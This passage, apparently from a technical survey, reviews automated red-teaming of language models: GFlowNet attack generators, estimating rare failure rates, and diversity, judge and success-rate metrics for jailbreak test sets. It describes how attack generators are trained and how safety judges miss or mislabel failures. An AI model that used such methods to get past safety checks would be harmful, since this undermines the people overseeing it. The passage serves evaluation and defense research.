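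Kim and colleagues also tried red teaming, with GPT-2 as both generator and target, following Lee and colleagues' setup. They describe the result as a slight improvement in success and variety, and show it only in a figure. They tested the teacher at temperatures of 0.02 and 0.05 and the ordinary GFlowNet at 0.06 to 0.08, so the comparison doesn't hold the temperature fixed. GPT-2's failures are also easy to find, so a teacher can't improve the search much. The experiment is an early sign that the idea works for prompts, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a chat model.

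### Training data or measurement

Yun and colleagues define red teaming as building a dataset for safety fine-tuning, and a changing target suits that purpose. The dataset needs enough examples of each kind of failure for the model to learn from, but it doesn't matter much whether C makes up 21% or 50% of the examples. It also doesn't matter if a repair fixes failures that no generator has found, provided that the final fine-tuning fixes them too.

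From the second round on, Active Attacks searches fine-tuned models that will not be deployed, so some of its prompts may exploit flaws that the fine-tuning introduced. This is a problem for a developer who wants to know how the deployed system behaves. Against the original Qwen model, 23% of the final generator's prompts failed, compared with 9% of the GFlowNet's. On Mistral, the figures were 2% and 1%.

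Running every prompt again on the deployed system and discarding the ones that fail would address these. It wouldn't recover failures that an early repair hid from later rounds, or correct the proportions. Half the pool might concern hate speech only because two of the five rounds happened to concentrate on it. Comparisons between versions of a system have the same problem, since each version would go through its own series of repairs and its pool would follow a different mixture.

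The adaptive teacher and boosted GFlowNets have an advantage for measurement because their target distribution stays fixed. They also work when the developer can query the system but can't fine-tune it, as with a model behind another company's API. A developer could still use Active Attacks to discover kinds of failure, add its prompts to the replay buffer of an ordinary GFlowNet, and train the GFlowNet against the unmodified system. This would keep the original target distribution, but none of these papers tests the combination.

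## How likely the discovered failures are in ordinary use

Stable-GFlowNet's prompts made their target fail 92.55% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often users will meet a failure. Kwon and colleagues trained the generator to write prompts that cause failures, so its success rate mostly measures how well the training worked. The generator could reach 92% against a target that fails on one ordinary prompt in ten or on one in ten million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how frequent the failure is. If users send a million prompts a day, a failure rate of one in ten thousand means about 100 failures daily, while one in ten million means about one every ten days.

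### Weighting the generator's samples

Let $u(x)$ be the probability that a user types prompt $x$, and let $b(x)$ be 1 if the prompt causes a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in use is

$$\mu = \sum_x u(x)\,b(x).$$

Sampling ordinary prompts is a slow way to estimate it. If μ is 0.0001, a thousand ordinary prompts contain no failure at all 90% of the time. With importance sampling, which Khalifa and colleagues used in training, the tester draws prompts from the generator's distribution $p$ instead and weights them:

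$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,b(x)\right].$$

Suppose failing prompts have a total probability of 0.0001 in ordinary use, and the generator draws half its samples from them, in the same proportions as users would. It then writes each failing prompt 5,000 times as often as users do, so each failing sample gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The other half of the samples count as zero, so the expected average is 0.0001, the correct probability. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 3% of that value. Reaching the same accuracy with ordinary prompts would take ten million samples.

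Now suppose the generator never writes the prompts that account for half of the failures in ordinary use. The failing prompts it does write have a total probability of 0.00005, so each failing sample has a weight of 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.00005, half the true rate. The tester can't detect this error from the samples. A common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which falls when a few large weights $w$ dominate. Here the 500 or so failing samples all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be.

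*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states that an unbiased estimate requires a sampling distribution that gives a positive probability to every case that contributes to the average. Language models meet this condition in theory, but an estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in almost every run. If the generator writes the missing half with a total probability of one in a million, each of those prompts has a weight of 50. About 999 runs out of 1,000 contain none of them and give an estimate of 0.00005. The remaining run gives 0.05, 500 times too high.

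The sampling distribution that gives the lowest variance is proportional to $u(x)\,b(x)$. As in the first section, this is a prior restricted to the failing set, but here the prior is ordinary use. Its normalising constant is the sum of $u(x)\,b(x)$, which is μ. For this target, the constant $Z$ that Kwon and colleagues removed from training would therefore be the number the tester wants. The $Z$ in the earlier GFlowNet experiments isn't a failure rate, because the rewards were graded scores and Lee and colleagues' prior was a model of harmful prompts.

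### Failure rates from a chain of normalising constants

Researchers who test autonomous vehicles already compute failure rates from normalising constants. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) distinguish *falsification*, the search for any failure, from estimating how often failures happen. They note that it is trivial to show that failures exist for a car in city traffic.

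Their method needs a simulator, a known distribution $u(x)$ of operating conditions and a safety measure $f(x)$, with a failure whenever $f(x) \le c$. It uses a series of Boltzmann distributions with falling temperatures:

$$\rho_k(x) = u(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\max(f(x)-c,\,0)}{T_k}\right).$$

The energy is the margin by which the system avoids failing. At infinite temperature the distribution is ordinary use, and as the temperature falls, only failures keep their weight. If $Z_k$ is the normalising constant at step $k$, then

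$$\mu = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}}\cdot s,$$

where $s$ is the share of failures under the last distribution. Four ratios of 0.1 and a final share of one half, for example, give a failure rate of 0.00005. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples, even though their product is tiny.

*Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio from samples at both neighbouring temperatures, and is more accurate when the two distributions overlap more. Sinha and colleagues therefore train a neural network to map each distribution onto roughly the same bell curve, which increases the overlap without changing the normalising constants. Markov chains move the samples from one distribution to the next.

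In one experiment, a simulated rocket had to land on a pad in gusty wind. Its true failure rate, measured with 50 million ordinary simulations, was 23 in a million. Using at most 100,000 simulations, neural bridge sampling estimated this rate with a typical error of about 10%, compared with 105% for ordinary sampling. A second rocket failed about ten times as often, but its failures were more alike. A developer who judged the two rockets by the variety of failures found could therefore have picked the one that failed more often.

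Programs with similar average scores can also fail at different rates. Two racing programs averaged 903 and 899, but the first scored 150 or below about 25 times in a million and the second about 9.5 times in a million.

Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of conditions is known, and warn that a mismatch with reality could cause overconfidence. Their method also uses the slope of the safety measure, which engineers can compute or approximate when the conditions are wind speeds or the curves of a race track, but not when they are discrete tokens.

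### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in text, using a setting simple enough to check the answers. The rare event is that the model's most likely next token is one particular token, such as an unusual word, not that the output is unsafe. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters. Each distribution draws every token independently, so the probability of any input is easy to calculate.

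The true probabilities lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Even so, the values for the rarest targets are based on about four occurrences. Each estimation method could run the model only about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times, and ordinary sampling would almost never produce the event in that many runs.

Their *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) tilts the input distribution towards the event:

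$$q(x) = \frac{u(x)\,\exp(M(x)/T)}{Z}.$$

Here $M(x)$ is the target token's logit, the raw score that the model gives the token before turning scores into probabilities. The result is a Boltzmann distribution with energy $-M(x)$. A Metropolis–Hastings chain samples from it by changing one token at a time, guided by the gradient of the logit.

The weight of a sample is $u(x)/q(x) = Z\exp(-M(x)/T)$, so this method does need $Z$. Substituting the formula for $q$ shows that the average of $\exp(-M(x)/T)$ over the tilted distribution is exactly $1/Z$. The chain's own samples therefore provide an estimate of $Z$, and the final estimate becomes

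$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{\text{event}} \exp(-M(x)/T)}{\sum_{\text{all}} \exp(-M(x)/T)}.$$

The first sum covers only the samples in which the event occurred. (The paper's pseudocode inverts the weights, but its main formula is correct.)

Estimating the failure rate requires a higher temperature than searching for failures. Suppose users type the four prompts from the first section equally often, and A, B and C fail, so the true failure rate is 75%. At $T = 0.1$, the tilted distribution produces the harmless D only twice in 10,000 samples, so a run of 100 samples will almost certainly contain no D and give an estimate of 100%. At $T = 1$, about one sample in seven is D, and the estimate is close to 75%. Wu and Hilton chose their temperatures by testing on less rare tokens, and report that little of the error in practice came from estimating $Z$.

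They compared MHIS with three other methods. ITGIS, also a form of importance sampling, adjusts each position's token probabilities separately, using the average gradient. QLD avoids searching for inputs that cause the event. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and recombines 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The baseline is the best constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

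| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The loss for an estimate $\hat\mu$ is $\mu/\hat\mu - \log(\mu/\hat\mu) - 1$. It penalizes underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. ITGIS does best on the smallest model. Wu and Hilton think it falls behind on larger models because interactions between tokens matter more there.

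The paper's other measure, squared error in the logarithm, is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, MHIS is typically off by a factor of about five and the constant guess by a factor of about 14. The improvement is real but small, given that MHIS uses gradients and exact input probabilities and the model is tiny.

Those results also include a correction that real testers couldn't apply. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton fitted a curve from each method's estimates to the true probabilities, which testers wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) dropped the correction and scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. MHIS and ITGIS often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no input that caused the event. QLD never had this problem,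 but it tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's method resembles Sinha and colleagues' chain of ratios. It estimates how often the model's activations pass a series of increasingly demanding thresholds, and multiplies the results. It was more accurate than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe may therefore prefer QLD, although part of its advantage comes from its tendency to overestimate.

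Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. Each weight depends on the prompt's probability under the generator and its probability in ordinary use. A trained language model gives the first exactly for any prompt it writes, but the tester still needs the second.

### Searching for failures that are likely

A tester can also make likelihood part of the search. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies *adaptive stress testing* to language models. Researchers in driving and robotics use this method to find the most likely paths to a failure. The attacker model adds text to a harmless Reddit conversation, and the target model continues from there. The target is Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, and the attacker starts as a copy of it.

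The reward adds three terms: how unsafe the target's continuation is, how unsafe the attacker's text and the continuation are together, and the average log-probability per token that the target assigns to the attacker's text. The last term makes the target model act like the prior in a Boltzmann distribution. During training, the attacker writes two candidate texts for each context, and the update makes the one with the higher reward more probable. The procedure doesn't need gradients through the target.

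The table shows the main results over three turns of conversation. Log perplexity is the negative of the average log-probability per token, so lower values mean likelier text:

| Source of the attacking text | Log perplexity | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Llama fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 4.42 | 5.7% |
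| Human-written attacks | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter succeeds about five times as often as the best baseline. Two of the four baselines have a lower perplexity, although Hardy and colleagues say that ASTPrompter beats them all on likelihood too. They also say its text is almost as likely as the target's ordinary output. The gap of 0.6 is small for a single token, a factor of 1.8, but over 20 tokens with these average values it makes the attack about 160,000 times less probable than ordinary output.

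The weight of the likelihood term controls the balance between likelihood and unsafe output, and training for unsafe output alone raised the perplexity. The results come from one training run, and Llama Guard 3 was the judge in both training and evaluation. When Hardy and colleagues ran each attacker against other models, success depended mostly on the attacker. The one based on Mistral-7B averaged unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 on all four targets, while the one based on the small TinyLlama averaged at most 0.07.

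ASTPrompter finds relatively likely failures but doesn't estimate their total probability. The untuned baseline is more useful for that because it samples directly from the model's own distribution. If users wrote the way Llama continues a Reddit thread, about 2.6% of turns would get an unsafe continuation. Users of a chat assistant mostly ask questions and give instructions, so a developer can't apply this rate to such a product.

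### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Much of the work since 2025 studies a different kind of rare failure, in which a model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then fail once because it chooses its tokens at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

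This kind of count is sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests will seem to get a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. The judge's error rate must have been lower than that for Olmo-3-7B, because only 17.9% of requests to that model produced a flagged answer. Unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers, most of the 74% of requests flagged for Llama probably did produce a harmful answer.

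Angell and colleagues estimate each request's failure rate by sampling answers from a less safe variant of the model, then reweighting them to reflect how likely the original is to give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 0.0001. They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

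Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event, and limit how far it departs from the original. They tested this method on events as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with probability below $10^{-7}$, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

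Other methods do not use a trained sampling model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Markov chain that edits whole answers, though in tests by Yang and colleagues, this kind of sampling found no events rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the event.

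*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It measures each query's *elicitation probability* $r$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and studies how the highest $r$ grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log r$ for the riskiest query by a constant. Suppose the highest $r$ is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then $-\log r$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it fell by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest $r$ would be 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

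Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. But they drew both sets from the same distribution of queries, generated by another language model. A red-teaming generator's prompts would not meet this condition, because they come from a different distribution than users' prompts.

### Obstacles for large models

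All of these estimates depend on a distribution of prompts, and no agreed distribution exists for a chat assistant or an image generator. Wu and Hilton suggest that a separate generative model could supply the inputs. A developer might fine-tune a language model on logged conversations and use its probabilities as $u(x)$. However, rare failing prompts hardly appear in the logs, so the model's probabilities would be least reliable for the prompts that determine the estimate. If it assigns failing prompts ten times their true probability, the estimated failure rate is ten times too high. Users also change their behaviour over time, especially those who are trying to cause failures.

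The weights become less stable as texts get longer, because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each token is 1.1 times as likely in ordinary use as under the sampling model, a text of 20 tokens has a weight of 6.7 and one of 200 tokens has a weight of about 190 million. Drawing half the samples from ordinary use and half from the generator keeps every weight at 2 or below. This prevents large overestimates, but it won't find failures that the generator misses and users rarely trigger. A large sample of ordinary prompts can put an upper bound on how common such failures are. If 30,000 prompts cause no failure, the tester can rule out a rate above 0.0001 with 95% confidence.

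Judge errors matter more for frequencies than for success rates. If the true failure rate is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the estimate will be about 0.01, or 100 times too high, however well the sampling works. A judge that misses a third of the real failures lowers the estimate by only a third. Li and colleagues' image classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of safe images, so on its own it couldn't measure how often a rare failure occurs.

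Human checks can correct much of this error if reviewers start with the outputs that have the largest weights. In a half-and-half sample of 1,000 prompts with the numbers above, about 500 flagged outputs are real failures, each with a weight of 0.0002, and about five are false alarms, each with a weight of 2. Those five account for 99% of the estimate, and reviewers would find them almost immediately.

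## How diversity and coverage of the test sets are measured

A developer who knows how often a system fails still needs to know how many kinds of failure a test set has missed. *Diversity* is how much the prompts in the set differ from one another. *Coverage* is how much of what exists the set contains, for example

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{kinds of failure in the test set}}{\text{kinds of failure that exist}}.$$

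Coverage is the share of a target system's kinds of failure that a test set includes. A set with 50 kinds of failing prompt has 83% coverage if the system has 60 kinds and 1% if it has 5,000, but its diversity is the same in both cases. Nobody knows the total for a real system, because a complete list would require testing every prompt, and the total also depends on how finely one divides failures into kinds. Kim and colleagues could count the modes their generators missed only because they had built the grid themselves. For real systems, researchers measure diversity and look for indirect signs of coverage.

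Many red-teaming papers don't measure the diversity of their attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 of these papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate, while 11 evaluate diversity.

### Average distance

The pairwise similarity reported in most of the experiments so far is one minus the average cosine distance. For $n$ prompts with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, that distance is

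$$\bar d = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Suppose a test set consists of $k$ equally large clusters. Prompts in the same cluster are rewordings of each other, with similarity 1, and prompts in different clusters are unrelated, with similarity 0. Two prompts picked at random share a cluster with a probability of about $1/k$, so the average distance is about $1 - 1/k$. The table gives this value for several sets of 1,000 prompts, along with two other measures:

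| Test set | Average distance | Clusters | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal clusters | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 equal clusters | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 equal clusters | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 equal clusters | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| One cluster of 500 and 50 clusters of 10 | 0.75 | 51 | 14 |

The average distance rises by 0.25 when the number of kinds of failure goes from 2 to 4, but by only 0.09 when it goes from 10 to 100, so the second increase is easy to miss. The last set has 51 kinds, but half its prompts are of the same kind, so its average distance is the same as that of a set with four kinds.

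The *Vendi score* also uses pairwise similarities, but turns them into an effective number of kinds. Put the similarities in an $n \times n$ matrix, divide it by $n$, and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one. The score is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

In the example, each cluster contributes one eigenvalue, equal to its share of the prompts, so $k$ equal clusters give a score of exactly $k$. Small clusters add little, which is why 51 kinds score only 14. In real embeddings, unrelated prompts usually have some similarity, which also lowers the score. If that similarity were 0.3 instead of 0, the 100 equal clusters would score 45 and the 10 equal clusters 7.7. The score can still rank test sets that share an embedding model, but it isn't a count of the kinds of failure in them.

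All of these measures should use only successful prompts, because harmless text is easy to vary. Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts succeed but are rewordings of one request, while the other 500 are harmless and unrelated to that request or to each other. The average distance between prompts is 0.75 for the whole set, the same as for a set split evenly among four kinds of failure, but zero for the successful prompts.

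### Overlap in wording

*Self-BLEU* measures how much of a prompt's wording also appears elsewhere in the set. BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares a text with reference texts and rises with the share of short word sequences they have in common. Self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others and takes the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{BLEU}\left(x_i,\ \{x_j : j \neq i\}\right).$$

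Lower self-BLEU means more varied wording, but not necessarily more varied subjects. The score can be low for fifty rewordings of one request and high for requests on fifty subjects that share a sentence pattern. It also tends to rise with the size of the set, because each added prompt is another possible match for the others. For the same reason, *distinct-2* and *distinct-3*, the shares of two-word and three-word sequences that are unique, fall as a set grows.

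In their appendix, Kwon and colleagues apply several measures to the same attacks:

| Method | Unique attacks | Average distance | Self-BLEU | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 353 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 2,396 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 214 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 78 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1,521 |

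Stable-GFlowNet ranks first by number of clusters and fourth of five by both average distance and self-BLEU, partly because of sample size. The in-context learning prompts have a vocabulary of only 353 words, so the figures for that method must describe only its successful prompts. There were about 26 of these, compared with about 950 for Stable-GFlowNet. This difference makes the self-BLEU comparison unfair to Stable-GFlowNet, but it doesn't affect average distance in the same way, so Stable-GFlowNet's average distance of 0.48 does indicate that many of its prompts resemble one another.

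### Where one cluster ends

Each cluster of similar prompts counts as one unique attack, so the count depends on the rule for grouping prompts. Kwon and colleagues use greedy clustering with a similarity threshold of 0.7. In greedy clustering, a prompt usually joins an existing cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's representative, and otherwise starts a new one. A higher threshold produces more and smaller clusters.

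When Kwon and colleagues raised the threshold, the cluster counts for most other methods soon stopped growing, while those for the two GFlowNets kept rising. They attribute the plateaus to a limited set of attack templates, and the steep rise for Stable-GFlowNet to its coverage of many distinct domains. A simpler explanation is that no method can have more clusters than successful prompts, so the count for a method with 79 successes levels off at 79 or below, while the count for one with 976 can keep rising. At the highest thresholds, even small differences in wording split a cluster. A large gap between methods at a low threshold would be better evidence of distinct domains.

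They also counted clusters with two other algorithms. *HDBSCAN* looks for dense groups and normally leaves isolated points out, and *Louvain* looks for communities in a network of similar prompts. These counts come from a single set of 1,024 prompts per method, so they differ a little from the averages above:

| Method | Successful prompts | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
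| Earlier GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Stable-GFlowNet ranks first with both greedy clustering and HDBSCAN, which makes its lead fairly credible, but the other ranks depend on the clustering method. The earlier GFlowNet is last with greedy clustering and second with HDBSCAN. Jailbreak-R1 drops from 78 clusters with greedy clustering to 8 with HDBSCAN, because nearly all its successes are isolated. Stable-GFlowNet's advantage over the earlier GFlowNet also shrinks with HDBSCAN, from about sevenfold to 4.5-fold.

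A raw count also reflects both the variety of the successes and their number. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for questions that language models get wrong. It reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and treats this as evidence that the count is a meaningful signal of diversity. But a model with more errors has more items to cluster, so some correlation would appear even if every model's errors were equally varied.

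Ecologists handle the same problem by *rarefaction*, which compares samples of equal size. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes form 78 clusters, and a random sample of 79 successes from Stable-GFlowNet could form at most 79. Stable-GFlowNet therefore can't do noticeably better per successful prompt, although it finds more clusters per prompt tested. Clusters per prompt tested matter to a developer who pays for queries to the target, while clusters per successful prompt matter to one whose staff have to read the successful prompts.

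### Embeddings and harm categories

The embedding model determines which prompts count as similar. Suppose one generator writes about ten subjects in a single style, and another about one subject in ten styles. The first generator will score as more diverse under an embedding model that mainly captures subject matter, but the order may reverse under one more sensitive to style. A threshold of 0.7 can also be strict for one embedding model and lenient for another. Kwon and colleagues varied the threshold, the clustering algorithm and the judge, but used one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, throughout.

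Measuring diversity by harm category doesn't require embeddings. If $q_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$, the categorical distance used in *Active Attacks* is essentially $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$. This has the same form as the average distance in the cluster example, so it also levels off as categories are added, rising only from 0.80 for five equal categories to 0.91 for all eleven. Counting the categories separates those cases better, but a single prompt is then enough to cover a category, so a generator that writes the same request a hundred times in each category gets the maximum score.

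The labels can also be wrong. None of the methods Kwon and colleagues tested produced an attack that Llama-Guard labelled as sexual crimes. After looking at the prompts, they think the classifier puts most attacks of this kind under violent crimes. An empty category may therefore result from mislabelling, so a developer should read some prompts from neighbouring categories before concluding that the search missed a kind of failure.

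### What judges disagree about

Diversity measures use only the prompts that a judge marks as successful, so the judge's errors affect them too. Wan and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to a request, on 520 requests with two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the same 1,040 answers to eight judges from published studies, and one of the researchers also labelled them all by hand. By her labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

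The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 answers and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that humans labeled as successes. The choice of cutoff also changed the measured success rate. With the same scores on a scale from 1 to 5, counting a 3 or higher as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

Two of the judges gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2's failure rate at 4.4% and Llama-3's at 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 successful requests to Llama-3 for misinformation. The moderation tool, which reads only the answer, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, and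 it has no category for misinformation.

A generator trained with either judge would get little or no reward for many misinformation prompts, and a diversity score computed with the same judge wouldn't reveal the gap. Wan and colleagues' study has limits, notably its single annotator and two old models, and they treat the labels as one reference point rather than as the truth.

False alarms can inflate measured diversity, because when a judge wrongly flags harmless answers to unrelated prompts, each prompt tends to form its own cluster. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a judge would count about 47 of the 949 prompts on which Jailbreak-R1 didn't succeed as successes, and nearly all of them as new kinds of attack. When Kwon and colleagues replaced Llama-Guard with ShieldGemma, Jailbreak-R1's count of unique attacks fell from 75 to 23, while Stable-GFlowNet's fell only from 134 to 107. False alarms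 by Llama-Guard could explain the larger drop, but so could real failures that ShieldGemma missed. Finding out would require reading the answers on which the two judges disagreed.

### Success rates from different papers

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid.

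Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a comparison that breaks the first condition is a published claim that one attack succeeded 89% of the time and GCG 31%. The 89% was based on the answer that a scoring model rated highest out of 392 for each request, whereas GCG got one answer per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then asked Llama 2 a set of harmful requests without any attack, 50 times each at a high sampling temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that their judge counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with about 50 tries and a slightly different judge.

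The methods in the previous sections also differ in when they count a prompt as successful. DREAM requires at least one of three images to be unsafe, while Kwon and colleagues require an average score above 0.5 over five answers. If a prompt causes a failure 40% of the time and the judge's scores are close to 0 or 1, it meets DREAM's criterion 78% of the time and Kwon and colleagues' criterion 32% of the time.

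Even with the same criterion, judge error can separate systems that are equally safe. If a fraction $\alpha$ of attacks really succeeds, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR 0.16 on one system, the measured rate is 0.46. If they are 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, it is 0.60. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target system and attack method. With those numbers one can solve the equation for $\alpha$, but correcting a cluster count is harder because one also needs to know which prompts were false alarms.

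Requests labelled as harmful may not be valid examples of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests that one published benchmark labelled as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine.

### What transfer shows

Prompts that work on models they weren't written for are evidence that the generator hasn't merely found quirks of a single target, but they are weak evidence of coverage. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE's prompts were nearly identical yet still succeeded 90.8% of the time on Mistral-7b. A test set that covered every failure of one system would also include prompts for failures peculiar to that system, which wouldn't transfer. A developer who selects prompts for transfer may therefore remove the ones that matter most for their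 own product.

### What a cross-attack test proves

An asymmetric result in a cross-attack test suggests that one method finds failures the other misses. Suppose method A finds only privacy failures, while method B finds both privacy and hate speech failures. A model fine-tuned on B's prompts will resist all of A's prompts, but one fine-tuned on A's prompts will still fail on B's hate speech prompts. DREAM, Stable-GFlowNet and Active Attacks all show this advantage over their main competing methods.

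The pattern shows that B's prompts trigger failures that fine-tuning on A's prompts didn't fix. Unlike a diversity score, this conclusion doesn't rely on embeddings or clusters, though it still relies on the judge. But the test only compares A with B, so it can't detect a topic that both methods miss, such as medical misinformation.

Several factors besides coverage can produce the asymmetry. One is the number of successful prompts in each training set. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the weaker training set had far fewer. The same was true in Kwon and colleagues' comparison with Rainbow Teaming. After fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, the target still failed on 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, but Rainbow Teaming had supplied only 38 successful prompts, according to one of the paper's tables.

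Differences in style could also make the test result asymmetric, even if both methods covered the same subjects. Kwon and colleagues describe the earlier GFlowNet's attacks as short and simple, and Stable-GFlowNet's as longer and more complex. A model that learns to refuse long, elaborate requests may also refuse short, blunt ones on the same subject, but the reverse may not hold.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more prompts of every kind. The model then resists more attacks, including kinds that its training prompts didn't cover. The benchmarks in the GFlowNet studies don't test for this broader refusal.

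Finally, the fine-tuned models may learn resistance from data they share. Kwon and colleagues add the two public collections that their generator started from to every fine-tuning set. PPO's prompts succeeded in 91.7% of attempts against the original target but in at most 0.03% against any fine-tuned one, whichever method supplied the other training prompts. The public collections may well explain this drop. Fine-tuning another copy of the target on those collections alone would show how much protection they give.

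A more careful test would use the same number of distinct successful prompts from each method, rewrite both sets in a common style, and include harmless requests in that style to detect over-refusal. It would also train a new generator against each repaired model, as DREAM did, because a fixed set of prompts can't reveal failures that neither method had found.

### Categories fixed in advance

*Quality-diversity search* makes it possible to measure one kind of coverage by listing the types of prompt before the search starts. Rainbow Teaming, the best-known example in red teaming, stores prompts in a table with attack styles along one side and topics along the other. The search takes a stored prompt, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, tests the new version on the target, and keeps it if it does better than the prompt already in that cell. If 80 of 100 cells end up with a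 successful prompt, the search has covered 80% of the table. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier prompts so that the search repeats itself less.

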